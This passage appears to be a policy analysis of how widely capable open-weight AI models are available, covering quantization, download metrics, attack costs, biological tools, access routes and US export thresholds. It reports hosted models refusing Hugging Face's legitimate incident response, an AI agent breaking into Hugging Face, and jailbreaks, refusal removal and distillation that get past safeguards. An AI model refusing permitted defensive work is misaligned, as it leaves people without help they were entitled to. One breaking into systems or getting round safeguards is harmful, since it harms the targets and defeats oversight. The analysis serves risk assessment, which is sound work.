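NVIDIA (2026) published a four-bit version of GLM-5.2 on 25 June, nine days after the original, and compared it with the eight-bit version on five benchmarks. The four-bit version showed almost no loss in performance on these tests. Two scores fell and three rose, and the average rose by 0.2 points. The largest drop was from 49.85 to 49.04, on a test of scientific programming.

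None of the five tests is about cyberattacks, and a small loss in accuracy per step can compound over a long task. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the original model completes each one 95 percent of the time. It then finishes the whole attack in about 19 percent of attempts (0.95³²). If compression lowers the rate per step to 94 percent, the model finishes only about 14 percent, which is a drop of more than a quarter. NVIDIA also had an interest in good results, since it made the compressed version and sells the chips for it.

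The assessor should repeat the matched test with the compressed model. If the model passes at eight bits but fails at four, the assessor should use the memory requirement and rental cost of the eight-bit version. How much a model can be compressed also depends on the precision of its published weights. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 to work with four-bit weights, so nobody can expect to shrink its published files to a quarter of their size, as they could with a 16-bit model.

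### When frontier performance reaches a gaming card

Even more people can run smaller models. Developers distill some of these from larger models and train others from scratch. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best models able to run on a single top gaming card, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

Epoch AI's data include, for example, a Qwen3 model with 31 billion parameters that the Chinese company Alibaba released on 29 July 2025. It scored 71 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1 was the first closed model in the data to score at least that much, almost eight months earlier. On the Artificial Analysis index, the Qwen3 model scored 53, which a closed model had first reached six months earlier. Its weights would take 62 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but the card has 32 gigabytes of memory,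 so the owner would need a compressed version and should check that it performs as well as the original.

Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, which takes about 2 gigabytes at four bits, scored 61.1 percent on GPQA Diamond, 11 months after the first closed model to do as well. But on MMLU-Pro, a broader exam, it scored only 52 percent and trailed by 17 months. Someone who saw only the first score might think a model small enough for a phone was less than a year behind the frontier.

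The estimate covers models released up to August 2025, more than a year ago, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from September and early October 2026 do not include a newer one. The best open models have grown since then. DeepSeek's R1 had 671 billion parameters in January 2025, and Kimi K3 has about four times as many. The delay between an open model that needs a server and a comparable one that fits on a gaming card may therefore have grown, even if open models as a group have moved closer to the frontier. Epoch AI's benchmarks also test general knowledge and reasoning, so the 6 to 12 months is not a sound basis for estimating when automated hacking will run on home computers.

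### The price of running an attack

AISI has published some of the few figures on the cost of using open models for a dangerous task. It priced a run of 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges at roughly $85 for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On single tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

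These estimates use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so it may have paid a different amount. Commey adds that the figures cover only the use of the model, not the attacker's labour, any hardware or the work of getting into the target network.

The price of a run also understates the price of a successful attack. GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11 of the 32-step attack, so a $46 run typically completes about a third of it. Dividing the price of a run by the share of runs that succeed gives a more useful number, the cost per success. If a model that costs $1.19 per run succeeded in 2 percent of its runs, each success would cost about $60. A model that costs $85 per run and succeeded in 60 percent would cost about $142 per success. The weaker model would be the better bargain if failed runs had no other consequences for the attacker. That is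 true in AISI's ranges, which have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. On a real network, the 49 failures for each success might well expose the attacker.

### Four dates for each model

Commey recommends recording four dates for every model: when it was announced, when hosted access began, when its weights were published, and when the actor in question first used it. Sometimes the first three coincide. DeepSeek published R1's weights on the day it announced the model, and OpenAI did the same with gpt-oss. But OpenAI published the weights of the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after the announcement.

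Moonshot AI opened hosted access to Kimi K3 when it announced the model on 16 July 2026, and released the weights on 27 July. An attacker willing to use the company's own service could start on the day of the announcement. One who wanted to avoid being monitored, and could rent a suitable server, had to wait at least until the weights were released. Someone with only a gaming graphics card would still be waiting for a much smaller model that could do the same work.

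Records of the same release can give different dates. ApX Machine Learning dates GLM-5.2 to 13 June. NVIDIA (2026) dates the weights on Hugging Face to 16 June and its own hosted version to 2 July. The 13 June date may be when the model was announced.

The fourth date is the hardest to find, but one case is unusually well documented. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its internal research models. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI help analyzing more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands, so they ran GLM-5.2 on their own hardware and finished the analysis. For Hugging Face, the fourth date fell at most six weeks after the weights came out.

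The closed models were on sale, but the defenders did not have effective access to them for this job. Commey cautions that nobody has compared the models on the same incident or measured how often such refusals happen, so we cannot tell from this case how much GLM-5.2 improved the response.

Attackers rarely announce when they start using a model, so they may have started months before the first use that investigators discover. According to Commey, nobody has yet measured how long attackers and defenders need to obtain a usable substitute.

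### What the counts of copies and use measure

Most download figures come from Hugging Face, which counts a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models there for the ATOM Project, which promotes American open models. By March 2026 it had counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, 723 million of American ones and 163 million of European ones. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million.

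Much larger figures appeared in August. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's claim of more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from a Chinese trade-promotion body, describes the same 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms. It also cites Hugging Face's counts for 2026 of about 2.045 billion downloads for Qwen, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta.

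The totals differ mainly because the sources counted different things. Lambert and Brand left out several kinds of model, such as those that only generate images, and removed suspicious spikes from their older data. They counted 476 million downloads of all Meta's Llama models up to March 2026, while AI World reports over 500 million for two Llama versions in 2025 alone. A download figure is therefore of little use without its list of models, platforms and dates, and comparing figures from two sources can suggest a trend that never happened.

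Automated and repeated downloads inflate the totals. If a software company tests its product after every code change, 40 times a day, on five machines that each download the model again, it generates 73,000 downloads a year. A bank that downloads the model once and copies it to 1,000 of its own servers adds only one. The error therefore depends on who uses the model, so dividing the total by a fixed number can't correct it.

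Small models account for most downloads, partly because automated tests use them so heavily. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), models with under 1 billion parameters made up 83 percent of all downloads from the site. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about 75 percent of downloads among the main language models. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as everything from OpenAI, NVIDIA, Mistral, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Such totals are almost no help in estimating how many people can run a model like Kimi K3.

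To compare models more fairly, Lambert and Brand calculate a Relative Adoption Metric, which measures a model's downloads against a target for models of similar size at the same age. The larger gpt-oss had 17 to 20 times its target, while GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2 fell short of theirs. This measure is better than the raw count for judging whether an unusual number of people have taken up a particular large model.

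Derivatives are models that people make by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting an existing one. Hugging Face identifies them by a tag that names the parent model. They are better evidence of skilled use than downloads are, because someone had to adapt the model, but the counts still vary. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted over 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face in March, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's share of new derivatives at 69 percent in February, while National Law Review gives roughly 40 percent for mid-2026. Lambert and Brand excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies merely converted to another format, but still attributed one spike to spam.

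Routed tokens measure use more directly. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosts, publishes how much text each model processes. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models' share of the tokens processed by open models rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026. National Law Review puts their share of all tokens on the service at 61 percent for mid-2026, but the lower number does not show a decline because it also counts closed models' tokens in the total.

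The measures can also contradict each other. Meta's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4 percent to zero within a year, although people still downloaded Llama and built on it. OpenRouter supplied figures only for the month's ten most used models, so the zero means only that no Llama model was among them. Xiaomi had 27.2 percent of the tokens, although its models are far less prominent in the download counts. One customer running automated agents can use as many tokens as thousands of people asking questions, and OpenRouter's figures leave out people who run a model on their own machines.

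A growth rate can't show how widely a model has spread unless the starting number is known. National Law Review cites a US government evaluation by CAISI that found downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. That is almost 11 times as many downloads, but it could mean a rise from 1 million to almost 11 million or from 100 million to almost 1.1 billion.

### Why one surviving copy is enough

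Mirrors are copies of a model that other people post, on the same site or elsewhere. For example, an unrelated Hugging Face user has posted a duplicate of Moonshot AI's whole Kimi-K2.6 repository, including the *Kimi-K2.6 Deployment Guide*. An eight-bit version of Z.ai's GLM-5 is on another hosting platform under the name *GLM-5-FP8*. Assessors can look for mirrors by name or by comparing the files' checksums, short codes that are the same for identical files. Compressing or fine-tuning a model changes the checksum, so a checksum search will miss altered copies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7 percent of downloads on Hugging Face went to models at least two steps removed from the original, all of which would remain if the original were deleted.

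A recall would have to reach every copy, including those on private disks that don't appear in any public count. Suppose 1,000 people each have a copy of a model, and officials have a 99 percent chance of getting each person to delete it, independently of the others. The chance that no copy survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. With 100 copies, the chance is only 37 percent, and anyone who keeps a copy can post it again. A recall is therefore hardly any more likely to succeed for a model with 10,000 downloads than for one with 10 million.

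Taking a model down can still reduce casual use. If the main hosting site and the big cloud companies drop it, someone without much skill may not bother to find a mirror, and cheap hosted access may disappear. A government considering a takedown should look at how many hosts offer the model and how many tokens they serve, since those are what a takedown could reduce.

### Small tools for designing biology

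Biological design tools are AI models that predict or design things such as proteins and genetic sequences. Many are small. A tool with 650 million parameters at 16 bits needs 1.3 gigabytes by the memory formula, which an ordinary laptop can provide. Some don't need to be installed. The *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* points out that researchers can use leading protein-engineering models in a web browser. Hardware excludes hardly anyone, so an assessor has to look at what each tool can do, whether people can get it and how much expertise it takes.

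In 2025, two research organisations, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, assessed AI-enabled biological tools for the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes the method. The researchers defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They found 1,131 tools by searching the literature and asking experts, picked out 367 that might be at the frontier, and narrowed these to 57 that covered a range of tasks and designs. They then assessed each tool's capabilities for misuse, maturity and availability, and combined the results into a single score.

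RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need individual follow-up. Several of the Red tools had capabilities such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Over 60 percent of the Red tools, or at least eight of the 13, were open source. Limiting hosted access to those tools or blocking future exports of them would come too late.

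The researchers chose the 57 tools for their advanced capabilities and variety, so the 23 percent rated Red (13 tools) is not an estimate of the share of all biological tools that are dangerous. A composite score can also hide whether a tool can still be restricted, which matters most for a control. A very capable private tool and a less capable one that anybody can download might get similar scores, but a government can still restrict the first. Anyone using the index to choose controls should look at the capability and availability scores separately. Zakaria also recommends urgent, deeper testing of the priority tools, since the index is a way to decide which ones to examine first.

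Most of the 57 tools were less than 18 months old when the researchers studied them, so a list from 2025 goes out of date quickly. RAND is developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which it plans to update continuously, eventually using automated web searches to find new tools. RAND will share summaries with the public and detailed assessments with trusted governments.

Expertise has been the main practical barrier to using these tools, and general-purpose AI may be lowering it. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites recent evaluations in which AI agents could choose and operate several biological tools, at least for the first steps. It adds that agents may increasingly be able to approximate restricted tools using published papers, public data and open-source software. A tool's accessibility score can therefore become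 outdated even if the tool hasn't changed, so an assessor should repeat the usability test with the best available agent operating the tool. The user would still need a laboratory, materials and practical skill to make anything the tool designed.

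## Adding the other routes and estimating access for each kind of actor

A hacker who can't run a large open-weight model may still reach the same capability through a hosted service, someone else's account or a rival developer's product. Assessors have to include these routes when they estimate availability, and make a separate estimate for each kind of actor, because a state agency, a petty criminal and a hospital can't all use the same routes. The evidence is fairly good for some routes, but there is almost none for others.

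### Routes other than a download

Hosted access is the easiest route to observe, because the provider can see its customers' requests. It can count refusals and closed accounts, but not the misuse it failed to notice. Outside investigators sometimes find that misuse later. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. This is good evidence that attackers use the model, but it doesn't show whether they downloaded it or used a hosted service. A provider could have cut them off only if they used a hosted service.

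A hosted service can also run out of computing capacity. Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Anyone who had not yet signed up then needed another way to access the model, even though it had officially launched.

An intermediary is a person or company that has permission to use a model and lets someone else use it, knowingly or not. Commey lists access bought through intermediaries among the routes open to a determined adversary, but has no data on how often it happens. The public evidence is mostly allegations. Goniomma's *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026) relays a WIRED report that linked the June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos to SK Telecom, a Korean company with access to Mythos, after US officials raised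 the company's alleged ties to China. This account is third-hand, and other reports traced the withdrawal to Amazon's bypass. Even if accurate, it shows only that officials feared this route, because it includes no claim that the company passed its access on.

Distillation from a hosted model means collecting the model's answers and training another model on them. The US government has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable, but the accusation is unproven. The commentator thezvi also calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" in *On Kimi K3*, but that is an outsider's judgement. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that several people in Washington want stricter measures against distillation to widen the American lead. To judge what such measures would gain, officials need to know how many months distillation saves a developer, which the accusation doesn't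 establish.

A distilled model doesn't necessarily inherit the original's refusals. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the company CTGT trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which refused questions that are politically sensitive in China or whitewashed its answers. CTGT's model answered a question about the detention of Uyghurs that a DeepSeek model had answered falsely. Refusals on dangerous topics may behave differently from political censorship. But if they don't carry over either, a model distilled from a well-guarded hosted one could be more willing to help with cyberattacks than the original, though less skilled at them because the provider blocked the answers it would have learned from.

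Hardly any public evidence exists on theft of weights. A company may not notice a theft, or may prefer not to announce one, so the absence of reports doesn't prove the rate is low. The leak of Meta's first LLaMA model is a poor guide, because Meta had already shared those weights with approved users. An assessor can only try a low and a high theft rate and see whether the conclusion changes.

The evidence is better for independent development. UK AISI / CAISI reports that four publicly released closed models completed "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, before Kimi K3 did. The capability therefore doesn't depend on one company's secret. However, a rival's closed model is a substitute only for people the rival accepts as customers. A government with its own AI industry might also have access to unreleased models, which public tests can't detect.

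### What a refusal test measures

For a hosted model, a refusal test measures a barrier that the provider can strengthen soon after the test. For an open-weight model, it measures how the model behaves if users don't modify it. UK AISI notes that once the weights are public, the provider permanently loses the option to strengthen the barrier.

Suppose an open-weight model helps with 10 of 100 harmful requests and refuses the other 90. A casual user gets help with about 10, but someone who has removed the refusals may get help with as many of the 100 as the model is capable of. The test result is therefore a lower bound on misuse. If the model complies with a dangerous request, that help is available, but a refusal shows very little about what a skilled user could obtain.

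CAISI found that even the lower bound for GLM-5.2 depended heavily on the kind of request. It wrote 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past refusals. CAISI then gave it 10 exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench, with up to 300 turns each, and it never refused. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks when the request isn't openly malicious.

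In biology, GLM-5.2 answered a smaller share of sensitive questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but a much larger share, and in more detail, than the American ones. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI hosted GLM-5.2 itself but tested the American models as the public gets them, with their classifiers on. This comparison is fair for someone choosing between an American hosted service and a private copy of GLM-5.2. Z.ai's hosted service might have refused more or less often.

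Testing a model only in conversation can be misleading. An assessor who had only Kimi K3's chat scores would probably have called it well protected. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, reports that Kimi K3 scored 0.975 out of 1 for staying safe over several turns of chat and did better than K2-Horizon on cyber and privacy questions. But when UK AISI / CAISI gave Kimi K3 tools and a target, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations.

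The hosting arrangement can also change the result. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own service with the provider's filter on, and through another host without a filter, and the safety results differed. The filter may not be the reason, because only the first set-up let the model reason before answering. An auditor would have to change only the filter to isolate its effect.

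Removable safeguards still have some value. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries will remove them but many opportunists won't. In his illustrative figures, the safeguards prevent 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13 percent less useful to defenders. An assessor should therefore use the refusal results when estimating what casual users can get, and ignore them for skilled users.

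### Filtering the training data

Developers can also try to keep a dangerous skill out of the model altogether by removing hazardous material from the training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) checked whether the makers of popular open-weight models report using this technique, called safe data curation, as well as training that makes safeguards harder to remove and tests of how well safeguards resist tampering. Removing a model's refusals doesn't release a skill it never learned. An attacker would have to teach it the skill, which takes data, computing power and expertise.

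The most detailed recent evidence comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October 2026. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot had found hacking material in the practice tasks for reinforcement learning and in the data for mid-training, a stage between a model's initial training and its final tuning. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept the general programming content. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the filtered model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the precautions.

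The previous model scored 33, according to Colville in *Closing in on Mythos 5*. Without filtering, the new model would have scored 90.5, a gain of 57.5 points. With filtering it scored 81.0, a gain of 48, so the filter removed about a sixth of the gain. An attacker who could retry would need about 12 percent more attempts for each success (90.5 ÷ 81.0 ≈ 1.12). Moonshot attributes the model's improvement at hacking to better general programming data. Colville concludes that filtering slows the growth of dangerous capability but doesn't stop it while general coding skill keeps improving.

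This is one company's result on its own test, and nobody has independently verified the comparison. Both scores are also near the top of the scale, where large differences on the hardest tasks can go undetected. But the evaluator Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro the highest cybersecurity score of any open-weight model, and the model refused none of the questions on safety grounds. Moonshot still published the weights on 5 November. Its stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and a model can meet that aim while giving attackers more capability than any earlier downloadable model did.

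Other Chinese developers are trying similar measures. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Alibaba presented its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Withholding the weights is more reliable because it doesn't require separating a model's hacking ability from its programming ability.

Filtering may also make a model less useful for defence, since defenders need software that recognises attacks. Nobody has published a matched test of how much usefulness they lose. The result for hacking may not apply to biology, where the dangerous knowledge may be easier or harder to separate from the rest. In both fields, an assessor should test the weights the developer released, including after fine-tuning.

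### Combining the routes

Commey treats the length of an actor's wait for an adequate substitute as random. One route is enough, so the wait ends when the first one succeeds. If theft would take three years, an intermediary 14 months and an open-weight release eight months, the actor waits eight months.

In the simplest version of the model, each route has a constant rate, written λ (lambda). The chance that a route delivers in the next month is then the same however long the actor has already waited. The chance that it has not delivered by time *t* is e^(−λt). If two routes are independent, the chance that neither has delivered is the product of the two:

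e^(−λ₁t) × e^(−λ₂t) = e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂)t)

The rates therefore add, and an actor with a total rate of λ has this chance of access by time *t*:

chance of access = 1 − e^(−λt)

For his example, Commey chose a rate (λ) of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. The average wait for a substitute is 1 ÷ λ years, or about 12.6 months for adversaries and 17.1 months for defenders. After one year of restriction, 61 percent of the adversaries have a substitute (1 − e^(−0.95)), compared with 50 percent of the defenders (1 − e^(−0.70)).

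Publishing the model would give it to everyone at once, but it adds nothing for those who would have had a substitute anyway. If *q* is how useful the capability is to an actor, release adds an average of

q × e^(−λt)

The table sets *q* to 1 for both groups.

| Time since restriction began | Adversaries with a substitute | Defenders with a substitute | Release adds for adversaries | Release adds for defenders |
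|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 38% | 30% | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 1 year | 61% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 2 years | 85% | 75% | 0.15 | 0.25 |

At one year, release adds about 28 percent more for defenders than for adversaries. In Commey's own baseline, the capability is slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). With those values, release adds 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders, so defenders gain only about 10 percent more.

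Opportunists have few other routes, so Commey sets their rate near zero, and release gives them almost the full value at every date. Suppose a country has 200 sophisticated criminal groups, 5,000 opportunists and 10,000 organisations that defend networks. At one year, release would have newly equipped about 77 of the groups, nearly all the opportunists and about 4,970 of the defenders. Whether the benefits outweigh the harm depends on how much harm each opportunist can do and how many of the defenders use the model.

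The model also roughly estimates the effect of closing one route. Suppose the adversaries' rate of 0.95 consists of 0.50 from open-weight releases, 0.20 from intermediaries, 0.15 from independent development and 0.10 from theft. (This split is invented.) If a provider shut out every intermediary, the total would fall to 0.75 and the chance of access within a year would fall from 61 to 53 percent. Even a control that completely closes one route can therefore make little difference to a well-resourced actor.

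### Why restriction can delay defenders more

In Commey's model, restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access time only if they gain access at a higher rate than defenders do. He assumes they do, and the case for this is that adversaries can use stolen weights or a false account, while a hospital can't. The hospital may also be slow to take up a lawful substitute. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that banks, healthcare providers and public administrations need documented data handling, audits and a supplier they can hold liable. A model file from a download site doesn't come with any of these.

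Doubts about particular models add to the delay. Colville reports that Cohere Labs ran a Qwen model offline and found that it tried to send a line of text to an Alibaba server in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. Other security companies reproduced the behaviour and thought it was more likely an accident than a deliberate backdoor. A bank's security officer might still reasonably refuse the model, but a criminal could use it without anyone's approval.

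The assumption can also be wrong. Restrictions often exempt selected defenders, as the June order on Mythos 5 eventually did, and those organisations may have almost no wait. Commey works out a case in which defenders find substitutes quickly (1.5 a year) and adversaries slowly (0.2 a year). After one year, release then adds 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders. In another case adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders, but they still gain more from release because the capability is five times as useful to them.

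If a state already has an adequate substitute for a model, restricting the model doesn't deny the state the capability. Restriction may still be justified because it keeps the model from opportunists, but the state's potential use is no longer a reason for it.

Commey built a fuller version of the model that also weighs misuse, benefits and irreversible losses, and ran it on 2,048 combinations of inputs. Keeping access controlled was the best policy in 18.3 percent of them. That share fell to 7.7 percent when he narrowed the input ranges and rose to 32.3 percent when he widened them. These shares are not probabilities, and they vary too much with the chosen ranges to justify recommending a policy.

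### When open releases follow a regular lag

The weakest assumption in the simple model is probably the constant rate. With a constant rate and an average wait of 5.5 months for an open-weight substitute, there is a 17 percent chance that one appears in the first month and an 11 percent chance that none has appeared after a year. Only about 20 percent of waits would last between four and seven months, which was AISI's overall estimate for recent open-weight models in cybersecurity. AISI's figures understate the real spread because they leave out capabilities that no open model has matched, but the releases still look more like a loose schedule than random events.

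An assessor can keep constant rates for the other routes and treat the open-weight release as an event with an uncertain date. With the invented split above, the adversaries' other routes have a combined rate of 0.45. Suppose an open-weight substitute arrives between months four and seven. The difference is large:

| Time since restriction began | Chance of access, all rates constant | Chance of access, open release in months 4 to 7 |
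|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21% | 11% |
| 8 months | 47% | 100%, for adversaries who can run the model |

The constant-rate model makes the restriction look weaker than it is in the first few months and stronger than it is afterwards. An official who relied on the model might drop a control that was still working, or keep one that no longer worked.

A regular lag also changes why defenders fall behind. Commey models the actors' waits as independent, but an open-weight release reaches everyone on the same day. The groups then differ mainly in how quickly they can start using it, which Commey represents in an extension as a fixed delay after release. Suppose the weights appear after six months, an attacker needs two weeks to set them up, and a bank needs five months to approve them. The attacker has the capability after six and a half months and the bank after eleven. Without the restriction,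 the bank might have bought hosted access from a supplier it had already approved.

The schedule can change. AISI's estimate of the lag has fallen since 2025, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes this to mean that the gap between controllable and openly available models is shrinking. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models.) Since then, Chinese developers have begun to filter or withhold their models, and China has proposed export controls on some of them. If those steps last, an average from early 2026 will predict the next open release too early. Commey suggests replacing the constant rate with a Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success can rise as an actor waits longer, but fitting it would still rely on a small number of releases.

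### What nobody has measured

Commey chose the rates of 0.95 and 0.70 for illustration and did not estimate them from data. He lists six quantities that a real assessment needs and that remain unmeasured:

- how long sophisticated actors take to obtain an adequate substitute by any route
- how long different kinds of defenders take to obtain one they can legally use, and what it costs them
- how long it takes to get from access to protection that somebody has checked and deployed
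- how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra defensive work wider access produces, and whether capability is cheaper to turn into attacks or into protection
- how often providers' controls block legitimate defensive work, how long an exemption takes, and whether sensitive material can stay on the defender's own systems

The last item is probably the easiest to start on, because providers already record refusals and could ask a sample of blocked customers what they were doing. The first is much harder because the actors involved have strong reasons to hide the answer.

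### The Hugging Face responders

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is a rare public example of a provider's controls blocking defenders. Staff first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, which refused because their guardrails, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". They then used GLM-5.2. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that running GLM-5.2 on its own machines kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

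OpenAI, whose models carried out the intrusion, confirms part of this account. By the time its staff got in touch, Hugging Face had begun containing the attack and reconstructing it with its own open-source models. Hugging Face did not name the providers that refused, so outsiders cannot check what those models rejected or whether an exemption was possible.

In Commey's terms, the responders' rate for the hosted route was close to zero for this task until someone granted an exemption. They got the capability only because an adequate open-weight model had come out a few weeks earlier and they could run it. Many organisations couldn't have done the same. Hugging Face had the hardware, and its engineers work with such models every day, while a hospital with the same logs and refusals might have had to analyse the logs by hand.

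The safeguards therefore delayed these defenders, but the case doesn't show how much they slow attackers. The intrusion came from an internal OpenAI evaluation with reduced safeguards, so it didn't test whether the public versions would have stopped a criminal. Hugging Face says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves. To learn how common the problem is, an assessor could give the same recorded incidents to several hosted and self-hosted models, count the refusals and time how long each provider takes to lift one.

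## How existing rules build availability into their thresholds

Regulators rarely measure availability directly. Most of the rules they have written or proposed for AI models use something easier to measure, such as training compute, parameter count, leaderboard rank or number of users. The American export rule of January 2025 came closest to an availability test, because it would have released closed models from control as open ones caught up. The government never enforced it, and its wording could have led to the wrong result in either direction.

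### The American control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created entry 4E091 on the Commerce Control List, which covers the weights of AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as an addition or multiplication). Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country, and the bureau would have presumed against granting one except for 18 favoured destinations, such as Japan and Germany. Foreign customers could still have used the models through apps and APIs without a licence. The Commerce Department ordered the opposite for Fable 5 in June 2026.

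BIS used computing power as a stand-in for capability because, for a given design, models trained with more of it generally perform better. Developers also know the figure in advance, since they set a computing budget before training starts. For a simple network, the rule gives this formula:

training operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of training examples

For each token, training a language model takes two operations per parameter to produce an output and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 60 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold.

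BIS chose 10²⁶ partly because of availability. It argued that controlling models trained with less computing would be ineffective because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign suppliers offered such models. The lower bound for supercomputers rests on the same reasoning. Because open models keep improving, BIS also needed a way to move the threshold from its January 2025 level.

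### Three exclusions for published models

4E091 did not cover models whose weights had been published. When BIS wrote the rule, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. The exclusion applied to both American and foreign models, so nobody would have had to prove that a non-US source existed, which Part 768 does require.

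People who download a model often train it further, and BIS did not want to control the result every time. A derived model stayed outside 4E091 unless its developer added more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of a floor that BIS defined separately, whichever was higher. The explanatory part of the same document gives 2 × 10²⁵ instead, so a company that had added 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations would have been above that figure but below the one in the regulatory text, which would normally prevail.

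The floor was the closest thing in the rule to an availability test. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download. It therefore set the floor at the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, using the most efficient published methods, and excluded any closed model trained with fewer. An aggregate of widely used benchmarks would determine which published model was best. To give exporters certainty, BIS added that the floor should not fall as algorithms improve.

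The floor would have had no effect until it rose above 10²⁶, when it would have replaced 10²⁶ as the working threshold. *The Parting Blow*, a reading of the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes this as letting the scale "float upwards" with published models. An exporter could classify its own model using official guidance or ask BIS to do it.

### Two open releases with opposite results

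The floor compares numbers of operations, but the reason for it is about capability. Comparing operations can give a different result from comparing capability, as two hypothetical cases show. In both, an American company wants to export a closed model that scores 70 on the aggregate benchmark, and someone has just published a model that scores 75.

| | Expensive to match | Cheap to match |
|---|---|---|
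| Closed model's score | 70 | 70 |
| Closed model's training operations | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Best published model's score | 75 | 75 |
| Operations needed to match it by published methods | 3 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Working threshold | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Closed model | Free to export | Controlled |

In the left-hand column, the open release raises the threshold from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶, so the closed model is no longer controlled. It also raises the allowance for further training to 7.5 × 10²⁵, which is 25 percent of the new threshold. In the right-hand column, anyone can download a better model than the controlled one, but the control stays because the better model took little compute to train. The explanatory text would have exempted the closed model in both cases, since it describes the exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model".

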